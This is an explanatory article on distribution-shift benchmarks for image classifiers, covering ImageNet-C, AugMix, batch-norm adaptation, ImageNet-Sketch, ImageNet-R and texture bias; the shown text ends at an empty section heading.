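# Benchmarks for distribution shift in image classification, from ImageNet-C to WILDS

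## What is distribution shift, and why do ordinary test sets miss it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is tested or used on. In image classification, where a program gives each picture one label from a fixed list, the shift can come from new weather, a new camera or a new country. Classifiers often lose accuracy under such a change, but ordinary test sets don't reveal the loss because their images come from the same distribution as the training images. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups built test sets that differ from the training data, including ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and WILDS.

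### The ordinary test

An image classifier learns from a training set, a collection of images with their correct labels. It is then tested on a test set, a second labeled collection not used in training. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's highest-scored class is correct.

Write x for an image, y for its label and f for a classifier with adjustable parameters θ. Given n training examples, ordinary training searches for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

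(1/n) Σ L(f(x_i; θ), y_i)

Here L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and the procedure is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The "risk" is the expected loss over the whole distribution, not just the n examples at hand. If L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the probability of misclassification (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*). Accuracy is not differentiable, so researchers usually train neural networks to minimize a smoother loss and report accuracy afterwards. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats this as standard practice.

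Empirical risk minimization (ERM) trains a classifier on images the researcher has collected, but the goal is to classify new images accurately. This relies on the assumption that every training and test example, an image x with its label y, is drawn independently from the same distribution P(x, y). If that holds, the average loss on a large test set comes close to the true risk, and a good test score means good performance on further draws from P.

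Most of these benchmarks start from ImageNet, a collection of photographs arranged by the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English. By August 2014 it contained 14,197,122 images. The relevant part is the subset used for an annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. Since 2012 this subset has had 1,000 fixed classes (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organizers searched for the class names on several image search engines, with some queries translated into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the class.

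The ImageNet organizers do not release the labels of the 100,000 test images, so researchers test on the 50,000 validation images instead. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) documents this practice, and *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still follows it for the same reason. "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always means top-1 accuracy on the validation set.

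Two models often serve as reference points. AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network, won the ImageNet competition in 2012. ResNet-50, from 2015, has fifty layers and became a default choice for experiments. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) report its ImageNet accuracy as 76%.

### Four ways for the data to change

A joint distribution gives a probability to every pair of image and label. It factors in two equivalent ways:

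P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P is the reference distribution, usually that of the training data, and Q is the distribution at test time. Test data from P are in-distribution (ID), and test data from a Q that differs from P are out-of-distribution (OOD). For an image x with label y, P(x) describes how often each kind of image appears, and P(y|x) describes which label is correct for a given image. P(y) is how common each class is, and P(x|y) describes what images of a class look like. Kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes and which stays the same.

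In covariate shift the pictures change but the relation of picture to label does not:

Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y|x) = P(y|x)

Suppose a classifier learned to tell cats from dogs on summer photographs and now receives winter ones. Its accuracy can fall even though the correct labels have not changed, because empirical risk minimization (ERM) counts errors only on the training pictures. Many different rules fit the summer photographs equally well but give different answers on winter ones, and nothing in the training loss favours the rule that gets the winter ones right.

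Label shift is the mirror image. The frequencies of the classes change and the appearance of each class does not:

Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x|y) = P(x|y)

The same classifier, trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, might be used on a kennel's website where nine pictures in ten show dogs. It can still classify clear pictures, but the best guess for a blurred one depends on how common dogs are, and the classifier was trained on data where they were much less common. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the effect with two classes and a single measured feature, whose values form a bell curve around −1.5 for one class and 1.5 for the other. When the class frequencies change from 50:50 to 80:20, the best cut-off moves towards the rarer class, and a classifier that keeps the old cut-off makes avoidable mistakes. Much of the literature calls this "prior probability shift" or "target shift".

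Concept shift leaves the pictures alone and changes the right answer:

Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x), while Q(x) = P(x)

British annotators would label a photograph of a black-and-white ball "football", while American annotators would label it "soccer ball". According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), this kind of shift occurs when classes depend on a frame of reference. More robust vision would not help, because a classifier cannot determine from the picture alone which convention applies.

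Subpopulation shift needs a different notation. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, treat the data as a mixture of groups, each with its own fixed distribution P_g. Only the weights of the mixture change:

P = Σ α_g P_g and Q = Σ β_g P_g, with β ≠ α

A pet album might have 90% of its pictures from indoors and 10% from the garden, while a test set has equal numbers of each. This change in group proportions is a subpopulation shift. A model that does badly on garden pictures can still have a high average accuracy on the album, but not on the test set. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is a score for this situation. If the groups are the classes, subpopulation shift is the same as label shift. Koh and colleagues use the term domain generalization when none of the test groups appear in training, as with photographs from a new hospital.

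Most data don't fit these definitions cleanly. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems where the input causes the label, and label shift for problems where the label causes the input. Labelled photographs fit either description, because the dog in front of the camera causes the picture, and the picture causes the annotator to write "dog". Moreno-Torres and colleagues also set aside cases where both factors of the joint distribution change, because they consider them rarer and too hard to solve. Treating these cases as rarer seems optimistic for image collections. A new search engine brings in different scenes, a new team of annotators draws the line between "mug" and "cup" differently, and both can easily happen in one dataset.

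### Why a held-out split cannot show a shift

If a researcher shuffles a set of labelled photographs and sets a tenth aside for testing, both parts follow the same distribution, P. Accuracy on the held-out tenth estimates the probability of a correct answer under P. The calculation does not involve Q, whichever of the four kinds of shift occurs.

A larger test set drawn from the same distribution, P, does not help, because the ordinary ImageNet score already measures accuracy on P precisely. At an accuracy of 76%, the standard error on 50,000 independent images is about 0.2 percentage points. Splitting the data into training and test sets also fails to expose a classifier's reliance on spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and a label that hold in the training data but not in general. If nearly every cow in the dataset stands on grass, this is true in both sets, and a classifier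 that responds to grass scores well on both.

ImageNet is slightly different because its validation images were collected separately from its training set. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the organizers gathered new photographs by the same procedure and divided them at random into validation and test images. The design even includes a small label shift, since the training set has between 732 and 1,300 images per class and the validation set has exactly 50. But the collection strategy and the voting procedure were the same, so the validation score doesn't measure how well a model would do if either changed.

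Statistics can partly get around this problem. For label shift and subpopulation shift, a researcher with class or group labels can compute accuracy separately for each class or group, then reweight the results to match the new proportions, if those are known. For covariate shift, the researcher can weight each example by the ratio Q(x)/P(x), so that pictures which will be common later count for more. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses this method and points out that the variance of the estimate becomes very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close together. Weighting also can't account for snow if the training data contain none.

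The method also assumes that P(y|x) has not changed. Amodei and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, and an untestable one because labels are scarce or absent where a system is in use. Unlabelled pictures cannot settle whether it holds. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) argues that, in its setting, the data alone cannot even distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Knowing how well a classifier performs on Q therefore requires labelled pictures from Q.

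Researchers can get shifted test images in two ways. They can modify existing images, for example by adding noise or blur, and keep the old labels, which Taori and colleagues call a synthetic shift. Or they can use sets of unmodified images that differ from each other, which is a natural shift. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and exact, because the experimenter knows what has changed, can apply the change to any image and can increase it gradually. Natural shifts involve lighting, scene composition, types of object and many other differences that nobody can fully list. They are closer to what a classifier encounters in use, but the resulting drops in accuracy are harder to explain. Much of the later research tests whether success on synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones.

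### What researchers knew before 2018

The theory predates the benchmarks. Shimodaira introduced covariate shift in 2000. In 2009, Quiñonero-Candela and his co-editors collected work on the wider subject in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, including a chapter by Amos Storkey on the ways training and test data differ. The terminology was still inconsistent in 2012, when Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed half a dozen names for the general phenomenon, including "changing environments" and "fracture points", and conflicting definitions of covariate shift.

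*Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (Saenko, Kulis and colleagues, 2010) introduced one of the first computer vision datasets for studying distribution shift, later known as Office. It has 4,652 images from three domains (an online shop's product pictures, a digital SLR camera and a webcam), and its main part covers 31 kinds of office object, such as staplers and desk lamps. A standard classifier of the time reached 54% accuracy when training and test pictures came from the same domain and 20% when they came from different ones. But the dataset has only 423 SLR pictures of the 31 categories, about 14 per category, so a two-point difference between methods on them could easily be chance.

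A year later, Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, asked whether the field's datasets were representative of the visual world. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Differences in subject matter explain some of this, since some datasets contain more city streets and others more landscapes. But when Torralba and Efros used only cropped images of cars from five datasets, the classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% for chance. Side views were overrepresented in one dataset, and racing cars in ImageNet.

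They then trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. For recognizing pictures with cars, average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 100) was 53.4 on test images from the same dataset and 27.5 on images from the others. This drop is strong evidence that datasets differ in ways that matter, but it doesn't cleanly measure shift. For pictures with people, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on the other datasets, because two of them were very easy. A change in score between two test sets combines the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty, and every later benchmark has had this problem.

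On the web page for their paper, Torralba and Efros complained that there was almost no effort to compare algorithms systematically across datasets. Those who tried had difficulty because the existing datasets had few classes in common. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* uses a testbed of twelve older datasets, in which 105 ImageNet classes have 95 counterparts in one dataset, 17 in Office and only 7 in another.

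In 2016, Amodei and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain and OpenAI, named robustness to distributional change as one of five practical research problems in preventing accidents with AI systems. They worried less about a model's errors than about its confidence in them. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong answers. A medical classifier with the same fault could give a wrong diagnosis that nobody thinks to check. They wanted a model to often perform well on a new distribution and to detect when it is performing badly, but top-1 accuracy on a shifted test set measures only the first.

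By 2018, researchers had definitions of distribution shift and ample evidence that accuracy falls on data that differs from the training data. Koh and colleagues note that early datasets for studying shift fell out of wide use partly because they were so much smaller than modern datasets. Anyone with a new network could measure its ordinary accuracy on the same 50,000 ImageNet images and compare it with other networks, but the field had no shared benchmark for accuracy under shift with enough images and classes to rank many models.

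## How does ImageNet-C measure robustness to corrupted images?

ImageNet-C consists of digitally corrupted copies of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 75 corruptions to every image and kept the original labels, producing 3.75 million test images. Researchers can test any ImageNet classifier on them without retraining it, so ImageNet-C gave the field a shared benchmark for accuracy under distribution shift.

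### The 75 corruptions

The 75 corruptions are 15 types at five levels of severity, and the types fall into four families:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (common in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (coloured specks that bit errors can cause).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

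Where possible, the corruption also varies from image to image; for example, each image gets its own fog pattern. The resulting shift is synthetic and, by design, a covariate shift.

Models should not train on these corruptions. In an earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) ruled out training on any of the 75. In the 2019 version, they only discourage it and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did it. The rule exists because networks tend to learn the particular corruptions they are trained on. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types, so a model trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter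 and saturation). They also allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, although it looks much like the Gaussian noise in the test.

### Average case and worst case

Most research on robust classifiers at the time dealt with adversarial examples, images that an attacker changes slightly in order to cause a mistake. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average instead:

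E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Here D is the distribution of ordinary images, and c is a corruption drawn from a set C according to how often it occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is a minimum:

min_{‖δ‖_p < b} P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(x + δ) = y )

The attacker chooses the change δ to defeat this particular classifier, and δ must stay smaller than a budget b. In practice, attackers usually choose a new δ for each image. Fog changes an image much more than any such δ does, but it isn't chosen to fool a classifier.

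ImageNet-C only approximates the average in the definition. The formula weights corruptions by their real frequency, but ImageNet-C has no data on how often frosted glass or fog affects photographs, and it weights all 15 corruption types equally in the final score.

### From error rates to mCE

Let E_{s,c}(f) be the top-1 error of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) adds up the errors at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

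CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A model's error on each corruption is divided by AlexNet's because some corruptions are much harder than others. For example, AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of images with changed brightness and 92.3% with impulse noise.

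Hendrycks and Dietterich report these values for AlexNet and ResNet-50:

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
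| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |
| Average | 78.9 | 76.9 | 105.0 |

The reported mCE is 76.7; the CE column averages 76.9 because its entries are rounded. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50 has an average accuracy of 39.2% on ImageNet-C. It therefore misclassifies 60.8% of the images, which differs from the mCE because the mCE is not an error rate.

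ResNet-50 is also the better classifier on clean images, with an error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. A lower mCE could therefore reflect better classification in general and no special resistance to damage. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative corruption error, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

Relative CE_c(f) = Σ_s [E_{s,c}(f) − E_clean(f)] / Σ_s [E_{s,c}(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

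The published formula lacks the brackets, but the published figures can be reproduced only by subtracting the clean error at every severity. The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

On this measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. In plain averages, corruption raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 78.9%, an increase of 35.4 points, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 60.8%, an increase of 36.9 points. ResNet-50 has a better mCE because its error on corrupted images is about 18 points lower than AlexNet's, but its error on clean images is almost 20 points lower, so the gap between clean and corrupted images is no smaller. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

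The paper's own results limit this conclusion, because some changes of architecture did reduce the added error from corruption, even though the best-known series of improvements had not. DenseNet-121, whose layers have many more direct connections, has a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8). ResNeXt-101, a much larger relative of ResNet-50, reaches an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

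### ImageNet-P and unstable predictions

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built a companion test, ImageNet-P, for very small changes. It turns each validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames using ten types of perturbation, such as sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time or slowly brightening it. The flip probability is the chance that a model's top prediction changes from one frame to the next, P(f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1})). For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. The mean flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten perturbations. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changes its prediction between 15.6% of neighbouring frames when the image is slightly rescaled. The mean flip rate ignores labels, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout gets a perfect score. It also ranks models differently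 from mCE. VGG-19, an older network, does worse than ResNet-18 on mCE (88.9 against 84.7) but better on mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8).

### AugMix

One way to lower mCE is to train on more varied pictures. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed a method that does this without using the test corruptions. For each training image it works as follows:

1. Build three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels.
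2. Apply each chain to the original image and average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend that average with the original image, again in a random proportion.

The program does this twice, which gives two altered versions of each image. The training loss then has a second term that penalizes the classifier for answering differently on the three pictures:

L(p_orig, y) + λ JS(p_orig; p_aug1; p_aug2)

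Each p is the classifier's list of class probabilities for one picture. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the three lists lie from their average M:

JS = ⅓ ( KL[p_orig‖M] + KL[p_aug1‖M] + KL[p_aug2‖M] )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. JS is zero when the three predictions agree.

With ResNet-50, AugMix lowered mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. On ImageNet-P, it lowered the mean flip rate from 57.2 to 37.4. Most of the benefit seems to come from the variety that random chains provide. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a small ten-class dataset, ordinary training gave an error of 26.9%. Random chains alone lowered it to 17.0%, mixing the chains lowered it further to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term lowered it to 11.2%.

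### Recomputing the batch-normalization statistics

Schneider and colleagues improved scores without retraining. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalization layers, which subtract a mean from the network's internal activations and divide by a standard deviation to keep the inputs to later layers on a familiar scale. At test time, a network normally uses the means and variances it stored during training. Noise or fog changes the activations, so their means and variances no longer match the stored ones.

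The remedy is to estimate the statistics again on the corrupted images, which requires no labels. Because a handful of images gives a poor estimate, Schneider and colleagues mix the new values with the old ones:

μ = N/(N+n) · μ_train + n/(N+n) · μ_test

The variance follows the same rule. n is the number of test images available, and N sets the weight of the training statistics. With all images of one corruption and severity, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2. It fell to 65.0 with eight images and to 71.4 with one. An AugMix model's mCE fell from 65.3 to 51.0. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), published at about the same time, also found a significant improvement from this technique.

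Schneider and colleagues infer that corrupted images still contain the features the network needs, and that shifted means and variances explain most of the lost accuracy. The second claim looks too strong. Full adaptation raises ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 50.7%, but its clean accuracy is 76.1%, so adaptation recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy.

The method also changes the test conditions. In the original protocol, the model classifies each image on its own, whereas the adapted model can use other images with the same corruption. That is realistic for a factory camera with a dirty lens, but less so for photographs from many phones. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, adaptation only reduced the error from 61.1% to 60.9%. Adaptation also didn't help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.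 One network's mCE stayed at about 52, and a larger network's got slightly worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Web images already contain blur and compression, a concern that motivated the later benchmark LAION-C.

### Fifteen corruptions, but fewer independent tests

An average over 15 corruptions suggests 15 separate pieces of evidence. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, checked this by asking whether training on one corruption helps with another. For each pair they compared a model m1 trained partly on corruption c1, a model m2 trained partly on c2, and a model m0 trained only on clean images. If R(m, c) is a model's accuracy under corruption c divided by its clean accuracy, the overlap is

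O = max { 0, ½ [ (R(m1,c2) − R(m0,c2)) / (R(m2,c2) − R(m0,c2)) + (R(m2,c1) − R(m0,c1)) / (R(m1,c1) − R(m0,c1)) ] }

A score of 1 means that training on either corruption is as good as training on the other, and 0 means that training on one does not help with the other. The three noises, the four blurs and pixelation overlapped most.

This affects which methods look good. Laugros and colleagues took four ResNet-50 models known for low mCE and compared their gains on those eight corruptions with their gains on the other seven:

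| Model | Gain in CE, eight overlapping corruptions | Gain in CE, other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Trained partly on stylized images | 10 | 5 |
| AugMix | 15 | 8 |
| Adversarial noise training | 21 | 5 |
| DeepAugment | 22 | 10 |

Schneider and colleagues measured a better mCE for adversarial noise training (63.4) than for AugMix (65.3). This lead comes entirely from the eight overlapping corruptions, since AugMix is ahead on the rest. Which model is more robust depends on how much a user cares about noise.

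Laugros and colleagues also found that two simple corruptions, a plain border around the image and a plain square covering part of it, had no overlap with any in ImageNet-C. Three of the four models did worse on these than an ordinary ResNet-50, by 3 to 9 points of CE. AugMix did 3 points better than the ResNet-50 on the border and no better on the square. A low mCE therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, even mild ones.

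### Training images that resemble the test

AugMix excludes every operation that overlaps with an ImageNet-C corruption, including contrast and brightness changes, and it uses no noise or blur. These exclusions may not remove all the overlap, because averaging several shifted copies of an image smears its edges much as motion blur does. AugMix reduced CE most on contrast (from 79 to 58) and motion blur (from 84 to 66). These gains may reflect robustness to corruption in general, or only to corruptions that resemble AugMix's own output.

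Mintun and colleagues (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built a second test set, ImageNet-C-bar, to examine this problem. It has ten new corruptions, including checkerboards, sparkles, concentric waves and the light patterns cast by rippling water. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, cite it among the evidence that robustness to synthetic corruptions does not transfer evenly to shifts that look different. Transfer to natural photographs is an even harder test. Some researchers now report results on both sets. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) does so for smaller datasets, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) adds a third set, ImageNet-3DCC, whose 12 corruptions account for the scene's three-dimensional layout.

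### The AlexNet baseline and the JPEG files

The choice of AlexNet as the baseline determines how much weight each corruption gets. One extra point of error on brightness raises mCE 1.6 times as much as one extra point on impulse noise, because AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness. In relative mCE the ratio is almost 4. A single corruption can therefore have a large effect on the score. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has a relative CE of 229 on JPEG compression, and without that corruption its relative mCE would be about 110 instead of 117.9. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet, which is right for their main finding, because the unscaled averages lead to the same conclusion.

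Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. A standard ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% in both the ImageNet-C paper and *AugMix*, but its mCE is 76.7 in the first and 80.6 in the second. *AugMix* does not explain the difference, which is about a third of the improvement it reports for its own method. Improvements over a baseline measured in the same paper are safer to compare than the scores themselves.

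A smaller complication is that Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. They disclose this but do not report how much it changes the scores. Researchers who generate the corruptions themselves without compressing the images are running a slightly different test.

### What severity means, and how researchers use the benchmark now

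Each of the five severities is a fixed program setting, which can have opposite effects on different images. Brightening makes an object harder to see in a bright photograph but easier to see in a dark one, as Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They measured damage by how much visual information an image loses, and found that ImageNet-C covers only part of the range from intact to unrecognizable. They compared networks with 7,718 online participants on 14 corruptions. No network matched people over the whole range, and the gap was larger than earlier tests had suggested. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) also warns that the same nominal level of damage may affect models differently.

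Recent papers use different severities. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), a study of models that adapt during testing, reports only severity 5, following earlier work in that field. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) also uses only severity 5 and reports top-1 accuracy instead of mCE. *SwordBench* (2026) excludes severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible. If people can't see the object either, the original label is no longer a fair answer, and the shift is no longer purely a covariate shift. An ImageNet-C result is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the severities and the metric.

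Researchers have also run corruption tests on models that work with both images and text, and *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews this work. Accuracy still varies widely by corruption. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, averages 25.7% accuracy on the 15 corruptions, with 13.0% under Gaussian noise and 55.0% under changed brightness.

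Wei and colleagues use synthetic corruptions to decide which images to test with a real camera. They applied nine types of corruption to images that a classifier had labelled correctly, and ranked the images by the average probability it still gave to the right class, with the lowest counted as riskiest. Then they tested the classifier on camera photographs of the same images, shown on a screen or printed on paper. Across 44 classifiers, the riskiest 20% of images contained 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean image instead found 58% and 36%.

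## What do sketches, renditions and deliberately hard photographs test?

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain drawings, paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They test whether a classifier trained on photographs can still recognize an object when its usual colour and texture are gone. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an existing classifier got wrong, and tests whether other classifiers fail on them too. Unlike ImageNet-C, all three consist almost entirely of unmodified images.

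### ImageNet-Sketch

In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch to test classifiers on images with no colour and little texture. They worried that classifiers depend less on an object's overall shape than on small patches of colour and texture and on spurious correlations, such as the sea behind most photographs of sea turtles.

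Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, restricting the results to black-and-white pictures. They took 100 results per class and deleted by hand any that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If fewer than 50 pictures remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. The finished set has 50 images per class, about 50,000 in all, like the ImageNet validation set.

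AlexNet, the only standard model Wang and colleagues tested, classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly, compared with about 56.5% of the ordinary validation images. It labelled an Afghan hound as a mop and a stethoscope as a hook, probably because the fur and the curved tube fit those labels when seen on their own. To reduce this reliance on small details, Wang and colleagues attached side classifiers to an early layer, each predicting the class from a single location in the image. They then trained the network to make these predictions fail while keeping its final answer correct. Accuracy on the sketches rose only to 13.1%. The retrained network got 1,617 sketches right that AlexNet had missed, but it missed 1,098 that AlexNet had got right, including keyboards with missing keys, which it labelled as crossword puzzles.

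### ImageNet-R

The ImageNet organizers told their annotators to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes in the styles this rule had excluded. Most come from Flickr, where the researchers searched for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" and "toy". Paid online workers selected the pictures that showed the class, and graduate students then checked the labels and removed pictures that fitted more than one class.

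Hendrycks and colleagues used a subset of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, choosing ones with many renditions. Strawberries, for example, are easier to find in art than radiators. The

 subset was also meant to make a model's mistakes serious. With all 1,000 classes, annotators would have had to tell drawings of Norwich terriers from drawings of Norfolk terriers, which look similar.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that ResNet-50 classified 36.1% of ImageNet-R images correctly, compared with 92.1% of ordinary ImageNet images from the same 200 classes. ResNet-152, from the same family but with about three times as many layers, scored 41.3% and 93.2%. These figures are not comparable with AlexNet's 12.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, because AlexNet is a weaker model and ImageNet-Sketch has five times as many classes.

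The two test sets also overlap, so a model's results on them are not fully independent. ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch but leaves out the mirrored duplicates, some entirely black images and the "pirate ship" class, which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly.

### Texture and shape

People recognize scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs, so a classifier that fails on drawings presumably depends on something drawings lack. Texture is the obvious candidate, but a sketch differs from a photograph in many ways at once, as Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. A network might fail because the texture is missing, or because it was never trained on black lines on a white background. The same ambiguity applies to the paper's finding that networks did much worse than people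 on silhouettes and outlines.

They therefore made images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, in 16 categories. Four standard networks had classified all of these pictures correctly. A style-transfer program, which redraws one image in the style of another, combined them into 1,280 new images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose one of the 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. The four networks classified the same images.

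When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks. The selection of pictures may also have favoured texture, because the networks had recognized every texture by itself, whereas the object photographs contained both texture and shape. The exact percentages therefore depend on the design. But people recognized nearly all the textures when shown them by themselves, and still answered by shape when the two conflicted, so the difference between people and networks is hard to attribute to the design alone.

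To find out whether the preference for texture came from the network design or the training data, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized ImageNet. They redrew every ImageNet image in the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. The outlines mostly survive, but the texture no longer indicates the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time in the conflict test, compared with 22% for one trained on the original images. Since the network design was the same, they concluded that the preference came from ImageNet.

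Further evidence comes from BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot relate distant parts of an image. Its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scored) was 70.0% on ImageNet. When trained and tested on Stylized ImageNet, it reached only 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Tiny patches are enough to classify much of ImageNet, so a network trained on it has little need to learn shapes.

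A ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images has a top-1 accuracy of 60.2% on ordinary ImageNet images, compared with the usual 76.1%. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones raises accuracy to 76.7%.

This training also helps slightly with real drawings. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports that an AlexNet trained on Stylized ImageNet classified 17.6% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, compared with 10.3% and 12.0% for two ordinarily trained versions. The stylized version may still depend heavily on texture, or sketches may be hard for other reasons, such as simplified outlines and missing backgrounds. Because either could explain the errors, a low score on ImageNet-Sketch isn't a measurement of texture bias.

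### Is a sketch a natural shift?

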